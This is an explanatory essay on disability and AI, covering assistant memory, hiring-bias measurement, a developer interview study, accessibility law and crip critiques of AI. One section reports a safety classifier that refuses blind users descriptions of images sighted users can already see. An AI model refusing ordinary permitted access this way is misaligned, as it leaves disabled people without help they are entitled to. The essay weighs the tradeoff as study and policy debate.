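Users can also supply the expertise themselves by telling the assistant about their bodies. Many assistants now keep such facts in memory across conversations. The 12 disabled Americans interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, published in September 2026, mostly disclosed their needs but not their diagnoses. One blind participant would only mention a screen reader and ask for fewer asterisks.

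Seven of the 12 participants welcomed the assistant's memory because it saved them from explaining themselves again. But the assistant also brought up remembered facts where they didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant, who was planning a trip, got the same wheelchair taxi company in every answer.

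At other times the assistant had the information and didn't use it. Five participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limit they had stated. Someone with spinal muscular atrophy, who can't stand, asked about a medicine and got a warning not to stand up too quickly. Better memory would fix some of these failures but not all. A participant with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder asked which jobs would suit them and was in effect told to get used to criticism. A writing assistant changed their description of themselves as an author "with" multiple sclerosis to an author "despite having" it.

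These 12 people's recollections don't show how often such things happen, but they suggest a test that a developer could run with little effort. Before recommending something, an assistant could check it against every limit the user has stated, and a tester could count how often the assistant still recommends walking to a wheelchair user.

Participants disagreed about how to control what the assistant remembers. Of the eight who discussed a "remember this" button on each message, four turned it down, one because people can't know in advance when a fact will become relevant. Others wanted to see what the assistant had stored, keep it out of some conversations or have it expire. How much people disclosed depended on whether they were thinking of the assistant, which seems not to judge, or the company, which keeps the record. One participant, who was quickly rejected for an internship at the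 company behind their assistant, wondered whether somebody had looked at their chats. There is no evidence that anybody did, but the fear alone could stop people from giving an assistant information it needs.

### A fair score for an unfair decision

Suppose a company repairs its résumé software until the CV with the disability awards ranks first 60 times out of 60. Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes's 2019 paper *What Is the Point of Fairness?* gives the crip objection to stopping at that kind of repair. One of their cases is software that checks video for signs of autism. Making it equally accurate for every group would remove one injustice, but doctors would still have the power to decide who counts as autistic and what follows from that. Bennett and Keyes want researchers to consider justice, including who holds power over the decision, as well as equal error rates.

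The same can happen in hiring. Imagine 100 disabled and 100 non-disabled applicants, and a program that rejects anybody with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Forty of the disabled applicants have such a gap, because of illness or because earlier employers wouldn't adapt the job, and so do ten of the non-disabled applicants. Adding or removing a disability award doesn't change the program's decisions, so the résumé test finds no bias, even though the program rejects disabled applicants at four times the rate of non-disabled applicants. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit because it assumes the disabled applicant's record is at least as good as anyone else's.

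A defender of measurement could reply that this shows the need for a better measure. Comparing rejection rates would expose the rule about gaps at once, provided enough applicants were willing to say that they were disabled. Firms also tend to fix harms that have been counted, because engineers can work on a number and managers can be held to it. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a hiring assessment already in use, which its developers had adjusted to reduce unequal results. Across 400,000 people, the adjustments worked for those who had used accommodations for colour-blindness, dyslexia or ADHD. *DisaBench* (2026), a Microsoft test for disability harms in language models, offers weaker support. Its developers worked with disabled people to define the categories of harm, which makes those harms easier to count, but the test does not fix them.

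The defender can also point to discrimination by human recruiters. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the experiments from 2005 to 2020 in which researchers sent employers matched applications. It found that disabled candidates faced discrimination at least as severe as that faced by candidates from visible ethnic minorities. An applicant with depression may reasonably prefer a tested program to an untested recruiter.

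Still, measurement can push a firm in the wrong direction. A developer could lower the score in Phutane and colleagues' test by training the model never to mention disability. The imaginary managers would then stop saying patronising things about the blind teacher, but they would also never ask whether the school's software works with her screen reader. To guard against that, the developer would need a second measure, such as whether disabled applicants got the adjustments they asked for, and would need to ask those applicants what else to measure.

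## Why do AI companies treat disability as an add-on?

Tests for disability bias are only useful if somebody inside the company has the job of running them and the authority to delay a launch. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who develop AI products at one large technology company. Many of them cared about disabled users but were much less sure who was responsible for acting on that concern.

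### Twenty-five people at one company

The researchers advertised by email to general and accessibility discussion groups, followed up participants' suggestions, and picked 25 of the 81 people who completed a screening questionnaire. All 25 had worked on generative AI, and 12 had also worked on accessibility. Six were data scientists, five were product managers, four were safety analysts, and most of the rest were researchers or designers. Seven identified as disabled, 16 did not, and two preferred not to say. In an hour-long interview, each person described one to three projects, explaining the goal, who was involved and what went wrong.

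The paper leaves the company unnamed, but all six authors worked there as researchers, and five list Google as their affiliation. (One is Cynthia Bennett, whose work on interdependence and empathy exercises came up earlier.) Staff may have spoken more freely because the interviewers were colleagues who understood the company, or less freely because they might have to work together later. The volunteers probably included more worried people than the average team does. One safety analyst said she had signed up to make clear that the company needed to do better. The researchers usually spoke to only one member of a team, so nobody else could confirm or dispute the account. The interviews are good evidence of how disability gets dropped from a project, but they can't show how often this happens or whether other companies do better.

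### Two rulebooks

The company has had accessibility guidelines for many years. They resemble the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard that web developers use, and they list specific faults, such as a missing caption, and explain how to fix them. Each team checks its own product and needs approval from senior leaders for an exemption. The guidelines cover screens and buttons, so they are of little use to a team whose product generates stories or images of people.

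More recently the company added guidelines on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work meant to keep AI fair and safe. A central team usually does the responsible AI reviews. These guidelines are broader, so reviewers have to interpret them. The company was still revising them during the interviews.

Several faults that participants had noticed didn't clearly belong to either set. One image model gave a disabled person an extra hand. Another produced an angry old man in a wheelchair when prompted for a disabled person. A research engineer found that the company's language models kept producing inspirational stories about disabled people, and suspected that this came from the cheerful tone their designers wanted.

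Responsible AI reviewers mostly tested for race and gender, although such faults seem to fall within their remit. A safety analyst said her team also tested for religion, but disability "was never a focus area". When a researcher suggested including disability, partner teams usually ignored or dropped the idea, sometimes citing a lack of resources. Another analyst reviewed software that detects people in pictures. The team had compared its accuracy across gender, skin tone and age, and seemed confused when he asked about people with bodily differences. Moharana and colleagues point to the influence of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that exposed unequal error rates by gender and skin tone in commercial software. It gave reviewers a clear model to copy, while audits of disability bias have had less effect on the field.

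Responsible AI reviewers could also miss ordinary accessibility faults. One admitted that for some launches her team never asked whether the product worked with a screen reader. The team raised accessibility problems that seemed "particularly salient", and she didn't know what the threshold was.

New rules would not have fixed everything. One voice product had no captions, although the old guidelines plainly required them, and the team panicked when somebody noticed. A user experience manager said this happened because nobody on the team had the job of remembering the requirement.

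### How disabled people disappear from the data

A data scientist analysing speech recordings found that some were unintelligible. A coworker said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this and there was no plan for handling such recordings, so the data scientist left them out.

Suppose a team has 1,000 recordings, can't make out 100 of them, and tests its software on the other 900. The software gets 810 right, and the team reports 90% accuracy. If it would have failed on all of the discarded recordings, the true figure is 81%, and for the people in those recordings it is zero. The team also won't hear about the problem through the product because, as another data scientist pointed out, people who can't talk to a voice product can't use it to complain.

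Recruiting disabled people for user studies might make up for the missing data, but the numbers are small. A UX manager said the company aims for about 10% of participants to be people who identify as disabled. In a study with 20 participants, that means two people to represent every kind of disability. The target is also low, since the World Health Organization estimates that 16% of people have a significant disability, and at that rate 20 people picked at random would include about three.

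The chance that a random sample contains at least one person with a given trait is

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of people who have the trait and *n* is the size of the sample. For a trait found in 1% of people and a sample of 20, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Share of people with the trait | Chance of at least one in a random sample of 20 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
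|---|---|---|
| 16% | 97% | 18 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A team that tests a voice assistant on 20 random people will probably not meet anyone who stutters, since only a little over 1% of people do.

The 10% target doesn't help with this. If everyone with the 1% trait counts as disabled, they make up about one in sixteen disabled people, so two disabled people picked at random will include at least one of them only about 12% of the time. That is slightly worse than picking all 20 people at random with no target. The target may still be useful if the company's ordinary recruitment reaches very few disabled people, but a team can't use it to find out whether its product works for a particular group.

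The obvious remedy is to recruit through a stuttering organisation instead of sampling at random, but participants described several things that made this harder. The company's standard recruitment form has three questions, too few to pick out people with a specific condition. One team, whose image model drew people with limb differences badly, thought of asking colleagues with prosthetic limbs but couldn't find such a group even in a very large company. A UX researcher wanted to study how staff who use assistive technology got on with the IT helpdesk, but the approval process took so long that the team had moved on by the time it ended. The company has these procedures partly to protect disabled people's personal information, and researchers also worry about asking too much of small groups. Both concerns are legitimate, but neither has to mean having no disabled participants. A standing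 panel of paid participants who had already given consent would probably address most of these concerns.

### Who pays?

People outside accessibility roles didn't need to be experts if they could find one, but the experts kept moving or leaving. A UX manager found help from someone on a related project, then lost that person to a reorganisation and layoffs. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered a central accessibility team that held office hours. By the time of the interview, as far as the manager knew, there were tools and templates but nobody to contact. One researcher saw this as a pendulum, with technology companies moving their reviewers into one central team and then spreading them across products again.

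When a team did identify a fault, it still had to settle who was responsible for fixing it. The UX manager's software team and a hardware team passed one accessibility problem back and forth "like a hot potato". Generative AI can add more parties, with one team building the underlying model, another building an application on top of it, and an outside customer publishing the output. A data scientist wondered which of them was responsible if the output was biased, and each could reasonably name one of the others.

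A research manager said the question of who would pay for the studies, the data and the staff came up in all of his AI accessibility projects. He thought teams should include disabled people in their original budgets, since disabled and ageing people are among their customers. Otherwise each team hopes somebody else will "pick up the tab".

In the meantime, people who weren't employed to do the work did much of it. The UX manager noticed that the requirements document for a new AI product did not mention accessibility. She added it, borrowed testers from another team and spent six months reminding everybody, until the company created a formal role. She thought it did so because people were tired of hearing about it. Volunteers also red-teamed the company's models, trying to provoke harmful answers, including answers about disability. The affinity group for disabled employees collected feedback,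 met senior managers and pressed for accessibility goals in the company's objectives. This is access labour again, and it benefits the company but depends on particular people staying in their jobs.

The research manager won over executives by arguing that features designed for disabled people end up helping everybody, as kerb ramps help people with pushchairs. But this argument favours features with wide appeal, and it will do little for somebody whose speech is so unusual that only a model trained on her own voice would help.

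### When a safety filter blocks the description

In one case the two sets of guidelines conflicted directly. A safety analyst was reviewing a feature that would let blind and low-vision people ask questions about an image. The team used a safety classifier to block inappropriate material, which could include pornography, in both the images and the answers. Sighted people could still look at a blocked image, but a blind person would be refused a description of it. The analyst thought the company should go against its responsible AI policy here because the refusal made the feature inaccessible.

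The argument for describing the picture is equal treatment. The picture is already on the screen, so the filter hides it only from the blind user, an adult who has not asked for protection. Filters also make mistakes. A nudity filter might refuse to describe a rash that someone is deciding whether to show a doctor.

Moharana and colleagues report only the analyst's side, but the company could give several reasons in reply. The software can't tell who is asking, and requiring proof of blindness would make blind users satisfy a new official. Children may use the feature too. A company has good reason not to describe illegal images in detail. The model might also wrongly describe an innocent photograph of a colleague in sexual terms, a harm that doesn't arise when a sighted person looks at the photograph.

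Much of the conflict would disappear if the company treated describing an existing picture differently from making a new one. The tool could describe pictures that a website shows to sighted adults. If the website puts a picture behind a warning, a blind adult could get the same warning and button to continue. Illegal material would stay blocked for everyone. Pictures on the user's own phone are harder because there is no website policy to copy, but the tool could at least tell the user when it detects nudity.

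Recognising faces is a harder case because it also affects the person in the photograph. When Facebook introduced automatic image descriptions, face recognition was among the features that blind participants requested most. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) recounts that Facebook withheld it to protect other users' privacy, then later offered it for people who opted in. *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* (2019) sets out the concerns about both access and privacy. Face recognition can tell a blind person who is approaching, as a sighted person would already know, but that same year San Francisco banned its use by the police and other city agencies because of the danger of surveillance. Opting in is a reasonable compromise, though *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* warns that it can leave blind people feeling that they are forcing a decision on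 their friends. The argument for access is stronger for the blocked picture, where there is often no third person with a comparable objection.

### What the law requires

Companies tend to fund what the law requires, so the law's scope matters. WCAG covers web content whether a person or an AI produces it. A chatbot's window has to work with a screen reader, and an AI-generated picture on a web page needs a text description. But as Moharana and colleagues point out, WCAG doesn't yet offer guidance on making a model's answers accessible or on removing stereotypes from them.

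Its publisher, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is working on a successor, WCAG 3. The September 2026 draft "still has several years of work" to go (W3C, 2026). It introduces the "assertion", a public statement that an organisation has done something, such as testing its captions with people who need them and fixing the problems found. The organisation would have to publish the date of the testing, but W3C lists the number of participants and their disabilities only among the details it recommends keeping internally, so the public might not learn either.

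W3C also has a task force writing a document on the accessibility of machine learning and generative AI. At its May 2026 meeting, the member revising the draft said it was not ready to show, and the group was still discussing whether to include AI agents (W3C, *RQTF meeting*, 2026). In late June, W3C (2026) recorded no news. So developers don't have a W3C standard for AI output.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, binds any company trading in the EU, wherever it is based, according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026). It covers only certain products and services, including online shops, consumer banking, ticket machines and some consumer electronics. Companies can show that they comply by meeting a technical standard, EN 301 549, which takes its web rules from WCAG. A new version of the standard, published on 2 September 2026, moves from WCAG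 2.1 to 2.2. The 2021 version applies until the European Commission cites the new one in the EU's Official Journal, which the National Disability Authority expects on 16 December 2026.

Accessibility rules require a bank's chatbot to be usable by a blind customer. If it tells her she is brave to manage her own money, she would have trouble finding a rule it has broken.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to comply with the European Accessibility Act and an older directive on public-sector websites (*Article 16*, point (l), artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under a recital to the Act, on the same site, providers should build accessibility into the design as far as possible. According to *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the duty brings no technical standard of its own and applies where a system already falls within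 EU accessibility law. Its main effect is to make accessibility one of the checks a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale.

That duty is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring program that a private employer buys in 2027 could be exempt from the accessibility duty for years.

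The same regulation may help with the discarded speech recordings. Companies often avoid recording who is disabled because the law treats health data as sensitive. Makers of high-risk systems already had a legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The regulation extends this legal basis to other AI developers and to organisations that use AI systems, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

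### How far this is from what crip HCI asks

Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published a standard in December 2025 that comes much closer. In the introduction, it says the standard is needed because disabled people are diverse but systems are "designed to favour statistical averages", which is the problem with the study of 20 people. At least 30% of the experts on its technical committees are disabled. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, organisations that follow the standard must pay disabled people to take part in design, give them a role in governance, report performance separately for different groups, offer an alternative to AI, keep a public register of harms, and set conditions for shutting a system down if accessibility gets worse. But the standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada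 can't enforce it.

| | EU accessibility duties | Canadian standard | Crip HCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a disabled person operate the system? | Required for the products and services covered | Required, including for the tools developers use | Necessary, but comes after the main decisions |
| Does it work well for disabled people? | Mostly outside these duties; separate bias rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | Developers test and report results by group | Disabled people decide what working well means |
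| Who takes part? | Article 16(l) doesn't mention participation | Disabled people, with pay, throughout | Disabled people choose the goals and lead |
| Who can stop it? | Regulators, if it breaks the rules | The organisation, under conditions it sets in advance | The disabled people affected |
| Can anybody enforce it? | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a serious weakness of the two columns on the right. A company can meet Article 16(l), just as it can meet a web accessibility guideline, without giving disabled people a say. The Canadian standard goes much further by giving them paid work and a place in governance, but whether that amounts to leadership depends on what happens when they say no.

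### What the practitioners would change

Based on their interviews, Moharana and colleagues propose checklists and guidelines that let a team verify that its AI product includes disabled people, and responsible AI training that covers disability as well as race and gender. They suggest that large companies examine how they sort problems that fall between accessibility and responsible AI, so that these problems reach someone. They also imagine a new kind of specialist who knows both disability and AI. Participants had tried or recommended simpler steps, such as putting accessibility in the first requirements document and budgeting for disabled users from the start.

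The sorting procedure is probably the cheapest option and would directly address teams passing accessibility problems to each other. A company could name one person to assign each problem to a team within a week, with the cost going to whichever team is launching the product. Creating a specialist post is also a good idea, but many specialists in the interviews left in a reorganisation, so the company would need to protect the post too. Checklists are weaker because a requirement can be listed and still not met, as happened with the missing captions.

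None of these changes has been tested in a trial. The proposals would also shift little authority. They would help current staff notice disabled people sooner and serve them better, but the same managers would still decide what to build and when to launch. Disabled employees in the affinity group already collect the evidence and take it to the executives, but this is far from leadership because the executives can still turn it down.

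## Do crip scholars want AI refused or remade?

Disabled people who can't stop a company from launching an AI product can refuse to use it and urge others to do the same, or they can use it and press for changes. Crip scholars disagree about which is wiser, though less sharply than those two options suggest. The fullest case for refusal is *Disabling Intelligences* (2025), a short book by Rua Williams, who also co-wrote the articles on crip HCI and counterventions. The case for remaking comes partly from *Cripping AI* and partly from disabled people who already use chatbots every day.

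### The eugenic inheritance

Williams calls *Disabling Intelligences* a "conscientious objection to top-down dictatorial automation of human thought and skill". Taylor Quinn (2026) quotes this phrase in a review essay also titled *Disabling Intelligences* and stresses that Williams does not reject new technology indiscriminately. Williams objects to automation that devalues work and, through it, the people who do it.

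The history behind the objection starts with eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Karl Pearson, who gave correlation its standard formula, held a chair of eugenics in London. American psychologists used intelligence tests to label people "feeble-minded", and states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Williams traces AI back through statistics to eugenics. Eugenicists separated worthy from unworthy lives, and Williams thinks AI is now producing "a separation between worthy and unworthy minds".

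A method's origins are poor evidence of how people use it today. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), for example, used Pearson's formula in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* to look for stereotypes about autistic people in chatbots' advice. Williams's argument about beliefs that people still hold is better. Williams calls these beliefs *metaeugenics*, meaning the norms and ideals that push people to conform in order to survive, and writes that metaeugenic thought is "something you can do to yourself". Williams had already used the term in a 2019 article on children's rights, *Metaeugenics and Metaresistance*.

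One of Williams's students relied on AI for writing. Williams told the student that their own work was good enough, but the student kept using AI and became less open about it. A. C. Riffer, in a review of *Disabling Intelligences*, thinks the story shows how little one teacher can do about a widespread feeling of not being "enough". That interpretation fits metaeugenics, but the student may simply have found AI quick and Williams's disapproval awkward.

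A concept this wide also invites an objection that a disabled man's parent makes in Persuasion's *When Everything is Eugenics, Nothing Is*. If trying to prevent disability in a fetus counts as eugenics, the parent argues, then everybody who has taken a prenatal vitamin is a eugenicist, and the word no longer identifies practices that harm disabled people. The essay is about pregnancy, but the objection also applies to AI. A woman who has a chatbot polish her letter and an insurer who uses software to deny her a wheelchair might both be acting on metaeugenic beliefs, but only the insurer has harmed anybody. Williams does use a separate word for the internalised belief, but it still contains "eugenics", so some readers will hear an accusation.

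### Which projects Williams would stop

Williams thinks that arguing about "AI" in general is unproductive because the term now covers almost any data processing. They sort systems into six types (automators, simulators, discriminators, predicators, amalgamators and subjugators) so that critics can discuss what a particular system does and how it tends to fail. Their examples of harm include lending software that discriminated against Black mortgage applicants, and AI that medical and insurance companies adopted for profit at disabled people's expense. They also criticise the use of generative AI for writing because it encourages conformity.

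Williams uses the term "Disability Diversion" for cases where developers justify a product by its benefits to disabled people but did not design it around what disabled people want. The developers may also collect disabled people's data. Unlike a disability dongle, such a product may be very useful to somebody else.

The book ends with a "Just AI Toolkit" in four stages: specify, observe, assess and rewrite. What a person can do depends on their role, and Williams distinguishes users, clients, builders, executives, researchers, reporters and governors. For example, a customer can decline to use an app, and an engineer can decline to build it. The last stage, "rewrite", suggests that refusal is one tactic among several.

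Williams states the position most precisely in *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, an interview on the publisher's website. They dislike the word "inclusivity" and repeat a line other advocates also use: "You invite me to sit, but it is still your table." They object to making a system fairer without asking whether its purpose is harmful. But Williams also thinks disabled people have distinctive ideas for decision-support software and lack the access and power to develop them. In Shift Space's *mycelium is technology is power is poetry*, Williams describes a research project on how disabled people arrange their own technology.

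Williams accepts technology that fills a social gap if it also makes the gap more visible and moves the public to close it. Luke Anderson's wooden ramps in Toronto would meet this condition, but AI agents that make up for a shortage of medical staff would not if they let governments keep underfunding medical training.

The 2026 reviewers mostly praised the book. Quinn admired its playful tone and thought metaeugenics was its most profound idea, and Riffer wanted it taught widely. Neither disputed a central claim. Riffer came closest by remarking on the limits of individual responses, which is in tension with Quinn's conclusion that people must "make changes within ourselves". Quinn's essay is not an independent assessment, since the Social Science Research Council published it and Williams is one of the Council's Just Tech Fellows. Neither reviewer discussed what a disabled person who relies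 on a chatbot would lose by giving it up.

They also passed over one of the book's strongest claims, which the AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Disabling Intelligences, reflections* (2026) quotes. Williams argues that as long as society treats some people as an "other", any attempt to align AI with human values will "simply legitimize the suffering of that other". This seems too strong. By the same reasoning, an unequal society could not write a decent building code, but unequal societies have written codes that require ramps.

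### Does "general intelligence" rank people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Tang and colleagues object that the people pursuing AGI have a narrow idea of intelligence and test models on skills such as mathematics and English, often against "human baselines", the scores of people who took the same test. Critics have long complained that IQ tests favour the abilities one culture happens to prize. Tang and colleagues add that such tests leave out communication by gaze, gesture and movement. An essay in Synapsis (2026) similarly criticises praise for chatbots that "sound human", which tends to mean sounding like a white American professional.

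Tang and colleagues give the example of Tony Iommi, the Black Sabbath guitarist who lost two fingertips. He adapted his strings, made covers for his fingers and changed how he played. This produced the darker sound that many consider the origin of heavy metal. An examiner who compared his technique with other guitarists' at the time might have found only mistakes.

Developers can reply that a benchmark is just a set of useful tasks. Finding the fault in a program is useful whatever anybody thinks of IQ, and a score of 90% implies nothing about the worth of a person who can't program. They are right about the score. AI systems have become very good at many such tasks, and critics who dismiss the results will misjudge what employers can now do with these systems.

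The reply is weaker on the human baseline. Suppose typical test-takers finish a 100-question test within its one-hour limit and get 80 right, while a model gets 85. A woman who types with her eyes knows the subject as well as they do, but can enter only 40 answers in the hour and gets 32 right. The model appears to beat her by 53 points, though its lead would be 5 without the time limit. The test fairly measures how much work she can do in an hour with that equipment, but it is a bad measure of what she knows. If the testers left people like her out of the baseline, nobody reading "better than humans" would learn of this problem.

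People can also put a useful test to a worse use later. Alfred Binet devised his intelligence test to help French schools find children who needed extra teaching, and within a few years American eugenicists were using versions of it to rank people. This supports Williams's concern about the "metaeugenic worship of intelligence", a phrase from *Disabling Intelligences* (2026), UMBC's notice for one of their talks. Not everyone who publishes a benchmark is ranking human beings, but the phrase "general intelligence" makes it easier to go from rating performance on tasks to rating people than "fixed 90% of these programs" does.

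### What disabled users say they get from AI

Many disabled people evidently want the AI systems that the *Cripping AI* framework would remake. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* describes disabled people as early and intensive adopters of language models, citing work in which blind people call ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and other users compare a chatbot to a diary. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and researchers' accounts of their own use, so it shows what people value in these systems, but not how many people use them. The paper's 12 interviewees were eligible only if they used an assistant at least twice a week or had cut back. Two had cut back substantially, and a third deliberately kept use low.

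Image description on demand is probably the clearest benefit, both at home and for blind programmers at work. It can also offer privacy, depending on how the tool handles the images. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said they would prefer one if the images went to a technology company.

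Many autistic people use chatbots for help with writing. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic. One of the main benefits was translation between autistic and non-autistic styles, which made up 86 of the cases counted (36%). One user said their "autistic brain" wanted to tell a colleague that they had already made contact three times, and ChatGPT turned this into a polite email. Others rehearse difficult conversations, check messages for sarcasm, or let ChatGPT speak for them when they can't. The paper also lists three kinds of risk. People who post about ChatGPT have stronger feelings about it than most, so the percentages may not represent autistic people in general.

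In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison by asking 11 autistic people to put questions about their own difficulties at work to both a GPT-4 chatbot and a person working with the researchers. According to Wohn and colleagues' summary, the participants preferred the chatbot, which was convenient and gave structured answers in an "earnest" tone. One said they trusted nothing else because "not every company or business is inclusive".

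Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) reports that a professional who helps autistic people find jobs was less impressed with some of ChatGPT's answers. It told someone who wanted friends to walk up to people and start talking, advice that anyone comfortable doing so would hardly have needed. The study measured which answers participants liked and did not check whether the advice helped them at work.

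### An autistic worker asks how to fit in

Suppose an autistic woman starts an office job, and her colleagues find her emails rude. They have invited her for drinks after work, but she is tired. She tells an AI assistant that she is autistic and asks how to fit in.

Wohn and colleagues tested how mentioning autism affects the advice language models give a user. They wrote 12 everyday dilemmas, each linked to a stereotype such as "introverted" or "obsessive", and had six models generate 120 versions of each. Every model then answered each version ten times with a statement like "I am autistic" and ten times without. In further runs, the prompt included the stereotyped trait or its opposite, to check that the trait affected the advice. This produced 345,000 answers.

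In the dilemmas about social invitations, mentioning autism made the models about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to recommend declining. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 74.4% of answers when autism was mentioned and 15.5% when it wasn't. Most of the models also advised autistic users to avoid confrontations, stay home from dates and stick to what they knew. Mentioning autism made little difference in the dilemmas about honesty or low intelligence. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current assistants.

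The first author, who is autistic, showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults. One was furious about the dating advice, while another thought the same answer made some sense. A third said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you". A fourth was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Some participants judged the advice more kindly after reading the model's explanation, which is a little worrying, since bad advice can come with a good explanation. Most said they would still mention autism if they asked for advice. Wohn and colleagues conclude that a difference in the advice is not harmful in itself, because the same difference may feel like bias to one user and personalisation to another.

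The woman in the office could also ask the assistant to soften her emails, which would probably reduce the complaints at once. But she would be masking, or hiding autistic traits, and Wohn and colleagues cite research linking that to serious harm to mental health. The rewriting also fails the test in Williams's interview because it fills the gap while hiding it, so her colleagues have no reason to learn that a blunt email isn't hostile. Andrew Begel, one of the 2024 study's authors, acknowledges in an article reposted by the Global Neurology Academy (2024) that some people see such chatbots as a practical tool for autistic workers, while others see yet another demand that autistic workers adapt.

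The alternative is to train non-autistic colleagues, which *NeuroBridge* does with a simulated chat. The user writes a message to a character who takes language literally, and the system offers three rewordings. If the user picks "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character asks whether the user wants a yes or a list of methods. The system then explains the ambiguity and suggests a clearer question. Three autistic students reviewed the design at three stages. The developers kept the word "autism" out of the prompts to avoid bringing in the model's stereotypes.

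Twelve non-autistic people tried it in one 90-minute session. On average, they rated it 5.8 out of 7 for helping them recognise differences in communication and 5.6 for whether it would influence how they talked to autistic people. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked an autistic colleague whether anything had changed. Most participants, including some with little experience to judge by, believed the portrayal of autism was accurate. The developers warn that users may accept a wrong portrayal just as readily. A similar system, *NeuroWise* (2026), adds a display of the simulated partner's stress. Its developers report that the AI's interpretations kept users from returning to blaming autistic people's deficits.

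None of this helps the woman this week, because her employer would have to buy the training and her colleagues would have to take it seriously. To ask for it, she would probably have to disclose that she is autistic, which can have damaging consequences at work, according to research cited in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025).

| What she tries | What she gets now | What it costs her now |
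|---|---|---|
| The assistant softens her emails | Fewer complaints | She hides how she writes, and checks every message |
| She follows advice to skip the drinks | An evening's rest | Less contact with people who may affect her next project |
| Colleagues train with a tool like *NeuroBridge* | Nothing until they finish it and act on it | Probably disclosure, and the risk of resentment |
| The team agrees to state in each message what it wants and by when | Clearer requests as soon as people comply | One awkward conversation, without a diagnosis |

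An assistant could sensibly suggest the last row, which needs no new technology. She could ask for the rule as something that helps everyone, and soften her most important emails until colleagues adopt it. The assistant should also ask what she means by fitting in, because she may want to make friends, get fewer complaints, or be left alone. Park and colleagues propose building help into messaging software so that users can understand the norms of different communities. A colleague who is about to take offence could then ask the software whether an email is rude or merely direct, and the woman would not have to change how she writes.

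### Can AI be disabled?

Laura Forlano, a design researcher who has type 1 diabetes, has used a "smart" insulin pump and sensor for more than ten years. In *Living in an Algorithmic Error*, she sets the system's messages beside her own account. On one day it prompted her to calibrate it at 11:34 in the morning and to enter a blood glucose reading 24 minutes later. It sent two low-glucose alerts in the afternoon, prompted her to calibrate it again at 6:04, and alerted her at 10:19 that its insulin was running out. Forlano calls some of her experiences "AI harms", but adds that she is alive to describe them.

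Forlano calls herself a disabled cyborg, drawing on the feminist disability scholar Alison Kafer. In *Living Intimately with Machines*, she asks how the world might differ "if we understood both ourselves and our technologies to be disabled". Engineers usually present a machine as the capable partner that makes up for a deficient body. But Forlano has to calibrate and refill her machine and get up for it at night, so each depends on the other. Northeastern University's *Reframing disability as 'a property of both humans and machines'* takes its title from her proposal.

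If the proposal to call machines disabled is taken literally, the social model doesn't fit, because nobody excludes an insulin pump. If "disabled" only means that the pump malfunctions, the proposal falls back on the medical model. The proposal works better as a question for designers about who will look after a machine when it fails. Ashley Shew's talk *Against Technoableist AI*, listed in InterAccess's database, includes worse cases than Forlano's. One company that made bionic eyes collapsed and left its customers without sight, and another left people with cochlear implants they could no longer use. A device is harder to refuse once it has been implanted.

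### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Williams argues that automation often creates new tasks, such as supervising the automation, that leave people with as much to do as before. Image description saves blind users some work but creates other work, so the balance probably varies with the task. The two sides also guess differently about what would happen in an office where every autistic employee used an email rewriter. Colleagues might grow less tolerant of blunt messages because they seldom saw one, or the autistic employees might keep their jobs long enough to change the office. Nobody seems to have studied this.

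Both sides accept more of each other's facts than their tone suggests. Williams doesn't deny that a chatbot can help a disabled person, and Tang and colleagues criticise AI that trains autistic people to act non-autistic. Andrea Puglisi and Anna Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, explore refusing AI while recognising that it can spare disabled and neurodivergent people draining work such as making outlines and timetables. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper object that generative AI spread largely without meaningful civic input, so more evidence that it saves time would not answer them.

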